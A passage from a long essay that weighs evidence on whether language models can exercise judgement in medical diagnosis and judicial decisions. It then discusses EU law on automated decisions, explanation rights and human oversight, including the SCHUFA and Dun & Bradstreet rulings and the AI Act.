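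Many trials of language models in medicine test doctors who receive a model's advice. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested models working alone, mainly OpenAI's o1-preview. In their most realistic experiment, the full version of o1 suggested diagnoses for 76 patients from a Boston emergency department, using the text of their health records. Two senior physicians did the same. Two others scored the answers without knowing where they came from, and usually said they couldn't tell whether the author was a person. The table shows how often each set of answers included the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

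| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model had its largest lead at triage, when the least information was available. By the time of admission, it was correct for 62 patients and the better physician was correct for 60.

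Deciding what to do for a patient is closer to judgement than naming the disease is. On five written cases about management, o1-preview had a median score of 89 percent. On the same cases, doctors with ordinary reference materials had scored 34 percent, and doctors with access to GPT-4 had scored 41 percent. Five cases is a very small sample, though, and in another set of cases the model did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that must not be missed than doctors did.

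These results are also old for this field. A preprint of the study appeared in December 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), and *Science* later published it without the word "superhuman" in the title. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared newer models with physicians on about 150 primary care cases. On an exploratory scale from 0 to 100, Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 for its choice of tests and 86.6 for its initial treatment, while the physicians scored 66.9 and 61.2. Google's Gemini scored only 62.9 for treatment, so the advantage over physicians depends a good deal on the model.

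None of this shows how a model would perform in charge of a real patient. In the emergency department cases, someone had already examined each patient and decided what to write down. The model and the physicians in the study had only that text, so the physicians could not hear how distressed a patient sounded, as they could have at the bedside. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors often have to decide where a patient should go and what to do immediately, and may do so without a firm diagnosis. They call for trials in actual care.

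The results are evidence against the view that a machine could not work through a hard case on paper. It remains untested whether a model would have asked the question that elicited the decisive fact recorded in the notes.

### A war crimes appeal

In medicine, researchers can often find out later what was wrong with the patient. Courts offer no such check, so legal experiments usually compare a model's decisions with those of judges, or with what the researchers think the law requires.

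In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) ran an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o that other researchers had already run on 31 American federal judges. The task was to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the paper that the language model Claude wrote and the two researchers lightly edited, says this was a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment used four versions of the case, which varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent.

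The judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, and so did law students who had taken part in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They concluded that the model was a formalist, meaning that it decided only by the legal rules.

A later experiment asked which state's law should apply to a car accident that crossed state lines. Posner described the results in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School reported in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the governing rules correctly every time.

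The war crimes experiment had only about eight human judges for each version. Running GPT-4o many times doesn't make up for this, because all the answers come from one model. But the finding has held up in a much larger study. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases, and the models were far more rigid than the people.

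### Whether rigidity is a fault

Posner thinks the models' consistency may be a weakness as well as a strength. He compared them to law students, who also apply the law rigidly, and asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" On this view, experience teaches judges to recognize when a rule would produce a result that its makers never wanted. For example, if a city fines anyone who drives in a bus lane, a court that applies the rule rigidly would fine a driver who pulled into one to let an ambulance pass, even though the fine wouldn't serve the rule's purpose.

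But the sympathy in the war crimes case came from how the defendant was portrayed. If a judge is more lenient with a likeable defendant, an unlikeable one with the same legal argument has good reason to prefer the model. A Washington Post article, quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the judges' departures from the law show their "manifest fallibility", their "superior wisdom", or possibly both.

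Whether judges do better by departing from a rule depends on how often the rule gives a bad result and how well they can tell when it does. Suppose a rule gives a bad result in ten of 100 cases. A model that always follows the rule is wrong ten times. A judge who departs from it in eight of those ten cases, but also in nine of the other 90, is wrong 11 times. If she departed wrongly only four times, she would be wrong six times. This is Meehl's broken-leg problem in a courtroom. An experiment built on a single appeal can't solve it, because it shows that judges departed from the law but not how often they were right to.

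Katz and Zamir report that models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by what was just disregarded the legal rules. People balanced the two. This is more troubling than rigidity, because a model that can apply either standard but can't weigh one against the other leaves the hardest part of the decision to whoever wrote the instruction.

The models may be rigid only because developers train them to do as users ask. Katz and Zamir found that the models became somewhat less rigid when they had to predict what a court would decide, so the models presumably encode some knowledge of how judges bend rules.

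A newer test suggests that the problem is shrinking. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with sound recordings, images and documents. For each case, lawyers wrote up three judgements. One was the court's own. Another applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and another argued from grounds that the evidence or the law did not support. The researchers gave models the evidence, the possible statutes and some comparable precedents, and measured which of the three outcomes each model's decision came closest to. These are the results for 128 of the cases:

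| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid version | Closest to the unsupported version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

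The top four models, all commercial, made 53 errors between them, and 39 of those were errors of excessive rigidity. Formalism is therefore still their typical mistake, though they seldom make it. The other three models, which anyone can download, more often relied on unsupported grounds.

These figures are surprisingly high. GPT-5.6 matched the court's exact sentence in 85 percent of cases, whereas magistrates in Harris County agreed with one another on a simpler bail decision only about 55 percent of the time. The precedents may have made the answer clear, or the model may have seen some of these cases in training, since the recordings were already public. Tu and colleagues changed the participants' names and withheld the outcome, but a model might recognise a case from its facts. Using only cases decided after the model's training would rule this out. No judges took the test either, so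 we don't know how close they would have come to their colleague's decision.

How rigidly a model judges also depends on the system built around it. Tu and colleagues built a system called JusticeAgent in which copies of a model first establish each element of the offence, and another copy then decides the case using stored lessons about how courts have treated similar circumstances. It raised Qwen's share of decisions closest to the court's from 54.7 to 85.2 percent without retraining the model. When the researchers removed the stored lessons, the mistakes moved back towards the statute's default. A program can apparently acquire some of a court's sense of when to be lenient, although it does so from a summary of leniency that judges have already shown.

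### What an ambiguous word means

Stader thought calculation had to exclude ambiguous language. American judges have started asking language models what ambiguous words mean. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, though the outcome of the case didn't depend on it, and described himself as "a pretty firm 'maybe'" on using models to interpret legal texts.

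In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen describe supporters' hope that language models will leave judges less room for personal choice by providing evidence of how ordinary people understand a word. That depends on the models' answers resembling ordinary people's.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested this with "reasonable", perhaps the most common vague word in law. A shop is liable for a spill on its floor if it took longer than was reasonable to clean it up, and no statute sets the number of minutes. The researchers asked 500 people and 26 models 25 such questions, each calling for a number, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, or how many weeks the police may track a suspect's car without a warrant. About half the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal one.

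The models' answers broadly tracked people's, but they leaned towards the government and companies, and were closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated respondents. A judge who treated the models' answers as the public's view would therefore give some people more say than others.

The models' answers varied less than people's, and some models occasionally treated "reasonable" as if it were a fixed rule. Part of the lower variation is expected, because Patel and colleagues asked each model every question 20 times, which is more like asking one person 20 times than asking 20 people. But *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found much more disagreement among people than among models, even across model families, settings and wordings of the question.

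Uniform answers help when a court needs one decision-maker, but they may make a group of twelve less accurate. Suppose a model's estimates have a bias of 4 and a noise of 1, while a person's have a bias of 1 and a noise of 6. Mean squared error is bias squared plus noise squared, so the model's typical error is √17, or about 4.1, and the person's is √37, or about 6.1. If twelve such people err independently, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error to √(1 + 36/12), which is 2. Averaging twelve models that share the bias of 4 still leaves a typical error of about 4.

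People can also tamper with how a model reads a word. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports a warning from a panellist, who cited research by computer scientists at Google, that somebody could buy expired web domains for as little as $60, fill them with misleading material and influence what a model later learns. An insurer with a large claim at stake might have a financial reason to do this.

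None of these studies quite tests judgement. Patel and colleagues gave no context and told the models not to reason, because they wanted to compare simple estimates. A court would know that the shop had one assistant on duty, or that a customer had reported the spill twice. A better experiment would change such facts one at a time and see whether a model's answer moves in the same direction and by the same amount as the answers of people who have thought about the case. Testing can settle whether models have this ability, and the existing results suggest that current models would do fairly well.

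### Noticing that the question is wrong

The people who prepare a test usually frame the problem for the model. Brodeur and colleagues asked for a diagnosis, and Posner and Saran asked whether an appeal should succeed. *JusticeAxis* leaves a little more to the model because it withholds the charge against the defendant. The commercial models named the exact charge in 78 to 89 percent of cases, but they chose from statutes that someone had already selected as relevant.

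People are not especially good at questioning a frame. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that early or smaller language models often made the same mistake.

A similar method would work as a professional test. Researchers could ask doctors and models which antibiotic to give a patient whose file shows no sign of infection, or ask judges and models how long a sentence should be when the facts don't amount to the offence. They would need to include plenty of ordinary cases, because a model that challenged every question would catch all the faulty ones but be useless. Katz and Zamir's results give some reason to expect models to do poorly on this test, since their models treated "follow the law" or "decide what is just" as the whole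 task.

Even a good score would leave part of the question open, because the researchers would have planted each fault and would already know the better way to frame the case. Kant's reflecting judgement is needed when nobody has a suitable concept yet, and we can usually recognise success at that only after other people have taken up the new concept and found that it works.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

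Language models readily give reasons, but Posner said in his lecture that it was "not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

His doubt applies to judges as well. He described how judges publicly justify their decisions in terms of rules and precedents, even when other things have influenced them. Models learn law largely from those justifications, so a model could become very good at writing the kind of reasons that judges give without learning what influenced their decisions. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, so an opinion that cited only legal grounds would have described GPT-4o's decision more accurately than the judges'.

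The auditor's method of changing one input can also test whether a model's stated reasons are complete. Suppose a researcher runs a model 100 times on each of two versions of a case, which differ only in whether the defendant is unpleasant or likeable. The model upholds the conviction 60 times when he is unpleasant and 40 times when he is likeable. If none of the 200 opinions mentions his character, they have left out something that affected the rulings.

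A more direct test is possible with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A researcher can stop the model halfway, change a step and let it continue, which nobody can do to a judge. If the model recommends a blood transfusion after citing a haemoglobin of 7, the researcher can change the 7 to a healthy 14. A model that still recommends the transfusion was not relying on that step. If the recommendation changes, the step had an effect, but factors the model did not write down may also have affected it.

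Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons had little effect on the models' decisions, in contrast to people's. The models may have decided first and then produced reasons to fit, or they may already have been processing the case in much the same way without being asked for reasons. Decisions alone can't distinguish these explanations, so it would be worth editing the models' reasoning to see whether their decisions change.

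For some purposes it doesn't matter what caused a decision. JusticeAgent may cite only facts that it has established from the evidence, its reasoning has to address every element of the offence, and it rewrites any opinion that breaks these requirements. A court of appeal could check such an opinion line by line, and a sound argument for a conviction is sound whatever produced it. But someone who suspects that a foreign surname counted against him needs to know the cause, which a sound opinion might not reveal. So the ability to justify a decision and the ability to report what led to it need separate tests, and there is much stronger evidence that models have the first.

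### Predicting words and understanding a case

Some researchers think none of these tests can show that a language model judges, because it isn't the kind of thing that could. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) base this argument on how the models work. They describe a model as taking a random walk over a huge network of text fragments, picking one after another. The procedure doesn't treat true continuations differently from false ones, so on their view the model produces true and invented statements in the same way. A larger model estimates the probabilities better, but they argue that this makes its text more plausible without giving it any access to the world.

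They list seven ways in which people and models differ: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and values. They worry most that users get the feeling of knowing something "without the labor of judgment".

The worry about users is well founded, as doctors' responses to wrong advice show. The argument about the models is weaker, because it describes how they produce text but barely addresses how the network arrives at the probabilities. We could accurately describe a judge's speech as a series of sounds, each more or less likely after the ones before, and leave out her thinking without showing that she had none. To predict what comes after "her potassium is dangerously high, so the doctor should first", for thousands of different patients, a network may need to track internally how potassium affects the heart. Calling the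 output a walk doesn't show whether the network does this.

Their point about grounding has better support. A transcript of "say that again and see what happens" doesn't record the tone that makes it a threat. When Tu and colleagues replaced the sound recordings in their cases with written descriptions, JusticeAgent's average score fell by 24 points, more than twice the loss from removing any other part. The descriptions left out much of what the system needed, but the result also shows that a model can use a voice recording when it is given one. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that such access is still derivative, because the model processes a recording and doesn't explore the world with a body. But this objection no longer gives a reason to expect the model to do worse.

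Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, reject quick dismissals of this kind. One common dismissal is that a model that fails on some easy variation of a task never had the ability. They reply that a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains it equally well. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because their input arrives in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so they never receive separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to poor eyesight. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the same chunking, which can split "therapist" into "the rapist", as evidence that models process strings of text rather than situations.

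The eyesight comparison seems right for counting letters, since a person who saw text only in chunks would struggle too. But it would be a poor excuse for a model that ignored justice whenever somebody mentioned the law, because seeing text in chunks doesn't explain that failure.

Another argument against attributing beliefs to language models is that their training to predict text is enough to explain their behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues don't think this is decisive either. They defend the modest view that we may provisionally say a model knows or wants something, as we do with animals, but should be much more careful about attributing consciousness to it. Freire and colleagues would add that better conversation can strengthen the illusion of a mind as easily as it can provide evidence of one.

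Whether language models can judge depends a lot on what judgement includes. If judging a case takes only knowledge of the facts and rules and an aim to decide it well, in the undemanding sense Grzankowski and colleagues have in mind, some models may already do it in some cases. If it takes conscious understanding of what prison is like, the experiments on diagnosis and sentencing provide no evidence either way.

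### Stakes and new cases

Smith's requirement that a judge be committed to the world can also be read in two ways. On the first reading, which concerns behaviour, someone who cares about the answer will ask for another blood test, object to a sloppy file or refuse to guess, even when it would be easier to comply. Researchers can test for all of this, and might find that some models do it more reliably than tired doctors. The second reading concerns what the decision-maker can lose. It excludes models by definition, at least for now, because a model wouldn't be ashamed of having convicted an innocent man.

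Judges seldom lose much by a mistake either, but they can be named, questioned and overruled. Posner values this even in a case so close that it could go either way: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can ..." A human's coin toss is no more accurate than a machine's, but he wants somebody who belongs to an institution and has to answer for the result. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that any person or computer can put words on a page, but it takes "something more" to make them a legitimate interpretation of a legal text, and supporters of language models haven't yet said what that is. No test score could supply it, because legitimacy comes from what a community has authorised. A community could authorise a machine, as the parties to a private arbitration might, but that would not change how well the machine judges.

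Stader's point about the open future can be partly tested. In a mild test, Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's performance on cases published before and after its training data ended. The model included the correct diagnosis in 79.8 percent of the earlier cases and 73.5 percent of the later ones, a difference that could easily be chance. It was therefore not merely reproducing old cases, though the new patients had diseases that medicine already knew.

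Stader also held that a program can't revise its categories while using them. A language model can produce an argument, in the middle of a case, that "family" ought to include a man's partner. But its weights don't change, and the model will have no record of the argument in the next claimant's case unless somebody keeps one. JusticeAgent keeps a similar record during its development. It tracks how reliable each stored lesson has proved, keeps or drops the lesson accordingly, and splits it in two if it holds in one country but fails in another. Stader would presumably still deny that this is learning, but if no amount of successful revision would change his mind, the disagreement is about what "learning" means.

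A harder test would use the first disputes under a new law, before any court has settled what it means. Judges and models would decide the same cases, and researchers would wait several years to see whose readings the higher courts adopted. If the models did as well as the judges, it would be hard to argue that models can only repeat the past, although the courts would still have turned one reading into law.

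## Whether the law should require a human decision, an explanation or both

People need protection when a program turns them down for a loan, a flat or a place in hospital, even while it remains unsettled whether programs can judge. A law can require a person to make the decision, or it can require the institution to explain the decision and let the applicant contest it. Those who fear that calculation is displacing judgement usually ask for a human decision-maker, while those who stress transparency usually ask for disclosure and a chance to object. California took the first approach when it required a qualified clinician to decide whenever a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

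A human decision mainly protects people whose situation the designers of a program did not foresee, such as healthy adults left homeless by a flood. But if an official approves every output in 20 seconds, an applicant is no better off than with the program alone. The main benefit of an explanation is that it protects against errors the applicant can recognise, such as a debt she has already paid. The explanation becomes a formality if it is too vague to act on, or if nobody with the power to change the decision listens to her reply.

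A human decision may lose much of its value even when the official is conscientious. Frost argues that officials' expertise belongs more to the institution than to any individual. If so, a law that has a single reviewer check an algorithm's output would preserve little of that expertise.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. People don't have to invoke this right, because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition with exceptions. An institution may fully automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides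 safeguards.

Williams (2021) points out in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* that public authorities can rarely rely on consent, because a citizen who needs something from the state is hardly free to refuse. Public authorities will usually need a specific law instead. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

The word "solely" in Article 22 looks like a large loophole. According to Busuioc, algorithms in the public sector mostly inform officials instead of making the final decision. If an official's signature were enough to exempt a decision, the article would protect very few people.

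The CJEU narrowed the loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan from how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

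In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected the defence that the credit agency SCHUFA only produced a score and left the decision to the bank. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers with low scores a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that in those circumstances producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have owed OQ, the loan applicant, an explanation of an automated decision, since officially it had not made one, and the bank could not have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

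The ruling did not ban credit scores. According to the CJEU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

The ruling matters to whether algorithms replace human judgement in practice because the court looked at what determined the outcome rather than who formally decided. The same reasoning could apply to some medical software. If a European hospital chose patients for extra help with a list like the one Obermeyer and colleagues audited, a patient below the cut-off could argue that the score had already decided her case, since no doctor was likely to consider it. She would have to show that missing the programme affected her significantly, and no ruling has yet extended the reasoning to such a case.

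### How strongly a decision-maker relies on a score

The CJEU did not say how often a bank must follow a score before the score plays a "determining role". Following it in "almost all cases" was enough, but agreement is a poor measure of reliance. The judge in Dane County usually agreed with the PSA's recommendation, but did so nearly as often without seeing it. A better measure would be how many decisions change when the decision-maker doesn't see the score.

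A test based on agreement would also be easy to evade. Suppose a bank refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its lawyers advise it to rely less on the score, so clerks pick ten of every hundred at random and approve them. The score now looks less decisive, but no one has considered any applicant's circumstances. A regulator would have to ask what the clerks knew about the approved applicants that the score did not reflect.

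### What a rejected customer must be told

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Scholars disagreed for years about what this meant. In Williams's account, Goodman and Flaxman thought it gave people a right to a full explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi thought it covered how a system works in general but doubted that it extended to particular decisions. Selbst and Powles argued that people should at least learn enough to use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision.

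The question reached the CJEU after an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, another credit agency, found that her credit standing was too low. According to the judgment on BAILII, a database of court decisions, the information the agency gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The agency told her nothing more, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so.

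An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought the agency should give the customer her own data, the formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a credit agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. It might tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, as datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* notes.

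A hypothetical agency could write to a customer: "Your score was 47, and the operator requires 50. We used your age, your address and how long you have lived there. If you had lived there for three years instead of one, your score would have been 52." A customer who had lived there for six years could then correct the mistake. But she couldn't tell whether the agency rates everyone in her district too harshly, which was Loi and colleagues' objection to explanations of this kind. She would need figures on how the score performs for different groups.

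Williams reports that Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute list six kinds of explanation that people may need: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, which data the system used, how it treats people fairly, how safe and reliable it is, and how it affects individuals and society. The CJEU's standard mainly entitles the person concerned to learn the reasons and which data the system used. An auditor can check fairness and reliability more easily than a customer can.

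The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved. This is better than what Loomis faced in Wisconsin, where the court that upheld his sentence never learned how COMPAS worked. An authority that sees the method can also check whether the explanation is true, which matters here because the customer was refused a €10 contract despite having "very good" credit.

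### Both duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires both human oversight and explanation for many systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the institution using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act spells out what human judgement requires in more detail than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 but, like the directive, sets no minimum time for a decision.

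For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, two people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person would wrongly confirm 40 of every 100 false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 16. That number rises to nearly 40 if the same likenesses mislead both people.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of a system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an institution bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it isn't limited to decisions based solely on automation, so having an employee make the final decision doesn't remove the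 institution's duty to explain it.

The two duties reach different uses in health care, justice and war:

| Use | Human oversight (Article 14) | Explanation (Article 86) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for public health services | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency triage of patients | Yes | Yes |
| Diagnostic software that is high-risk only as a medical device | Yes | No |
| Helping a court to interpret facts and apply the law | Yes | Yes |
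| Helping police to assess the risk of reoffending | Yes | Yes, with possible exceptions |
| Systems used exclusively for military purposes | No | No |

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a patient the right to ask how software affected her place in an emergency queue, but not how diagnostic software influenced the choice of her treatment. She may still have that second right under the GDPR or her country's rules on consent to treatment. The Act does not cover military systems, so it would not apply to an army's targeting software even if the army used it to choose individual people.

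Not all of these protections are in force yet, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as triage and the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

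Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws like Article 14 rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, as Article 22 does. Others stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court also stressed in *Loomis*. Still others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

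Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, because they defer to wrong advice, override correct advice, and often get little help from explanations. Workload is part of the problem. He told the Financial Times, in discussing decisions to ban Gmail accounts, that overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

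He also thinks the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a doubtful tool and assure the public that an official always decides. When something goes wrong, the company that supplied the tool can blame the official, who had little chance of catching the mistake. SCHUFA used a milder version of this defence when it argued that its clients made the decisions.

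Green therefore wants to shift the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

British law already contains a weaker duty of this kind. Public authorities must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, and in *Bridges* the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done enough to meet this duty when they used automated facial recognition. Williams reports that the system had produced 290 alerts over about a year, of which 208 were false. A police officer saw no ethnic bias, because 98 percent of the people correctly matched and 98.5 percent of those wrongly matched were white.

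These figures can't rule out bias, because nobody knew who had walked past the cameras without causing an alert. About 205 of the people wrongly matched were white and three were not. If 98.5 percent of the crowd was white, the false alert rate was the same for both groups. If 99.5 percent was white, the rate was about three times as high for everyone else as for white people. The force also didn't know what data the system had learned from, because the supplier withheld the details as commercially sensitive. Even a conscientious officer at the screen could not have supplied this missing information, which supports Green's view that institutions must do some of the checking before they adopt a system.

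### Oversight as something to design and test

Green's evidence is a strong reason not to assume that oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails. Radiologists investigated surprising results when they had neighbouring images to check them against, and doctors did better when each of a chatbot's recommendations came with a rating.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it should be designed and tested like any other safeguard. An agency could give reviewers independent evidence and enough time, have them record an opinion before they see the score, and include some cases with deliberately wrong scores. If reviewers failed to catch these errors, the agency would have to change the review process or stop claiming that a person was checking.

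Such tests would need to be repeated after the program is updated, because an update can make human review harmful even if the reviewers work as before. Suppose a program gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. Reviewers reverse 60 percent of the wrong decisions and 2 percent of the correct ones, so they fix 30 mistakes and make 19 new ones, which leaves 39. An update then cuts the program's mistakes to 20. At the same reversal rates, the reviewers fix 12 and make about 20 new ones, which raises the total from 20 to about 28.

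Green would accept much of this, since he also wants agencies to test oversight before adoption and monitor it afterwards. The remaining disagreement is over what to do when there is no evidence. Most of the policies he reviewed let an agency go ahead once it has named an overseer, while his proposal would make it wait. His rule is safer where the algorithm would add a new power, such as scanning faces in a crowd. It is harder to defend where the algorithm would replace officials whose own errors nobody has measured, because waiting leaves those officials in charge. Public review could also become a formality if council members approve a 200-page justification without reading it.

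### Judges who use AI themselves

Judges may also use AI in a decision on their own initiative, by asking a chatbot to summarise the evidence or explain a point of law. The introductory notes to the AI Act state that such tools may support judges but must not replace them, and that a human must still make the final decision.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI): Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), the judiciary of England and Wales allows judges to use AI to summarise text or help with administrative work, but advises against using it for legal analysis or for research they can't check independently. Judges must not enter private information into a public chatbot, and they remain personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. They generally don't have to disclose the preparatory work behind a judgment.

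The guidance thus protects the human decision and requires little disclosure. That is reasonable if a judge has used AI to shorten a speech, but less reassuring if a chatbot's summary of 3,000 pages left out a witness who supported the losing side. The judge might reason soundly from the summary, and the loser would have no reason to suspect an omission. A duty to disclose AI summaries of evidence would let the parties check them, with little effect on the judge's independence.

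### Evidence that would show which duty works

A country could compare the two duties in a randomised trial before requiring either one everywhere. A housing agency that uses a program to assess applicants might randomly divide those it refuses into four groups. The first would get the usual letter, the second a review by an official, the third a specific explanation and an easy way to appeal, and the fourth both the review and the explanation. Independent assessors would then examine a sample of cases from each group in depth to find out how many wrong refusals the agency had corrected and how many correct ones it had reversed.

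The explanation would protect only people who used it to appeal. Suppose 100 refusals were wrong. If 20 of those applicants appealed and 80 percent of them won, appeals would correct 16 mistakes. A review that caught 30 percent of the wrong refusals would correct 30, including some for people who would never have appealed. But if free advice raised the number of appeals to 50 and the same share succeeded, appeals would correct 40. The trial should therefore record who appeals, since people who are ill or can't read the letter may be the least likely to do so.

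It should also record the reason for each reversal. If officials mostly corrected typing errors that applicants could have spotted themselves, a good explanation might do the same job more cheaply. If they mostly noticed circumstances that the program could not take into account, an explanation alone would not be enough, because applicants would still need someone able to act on what they said.
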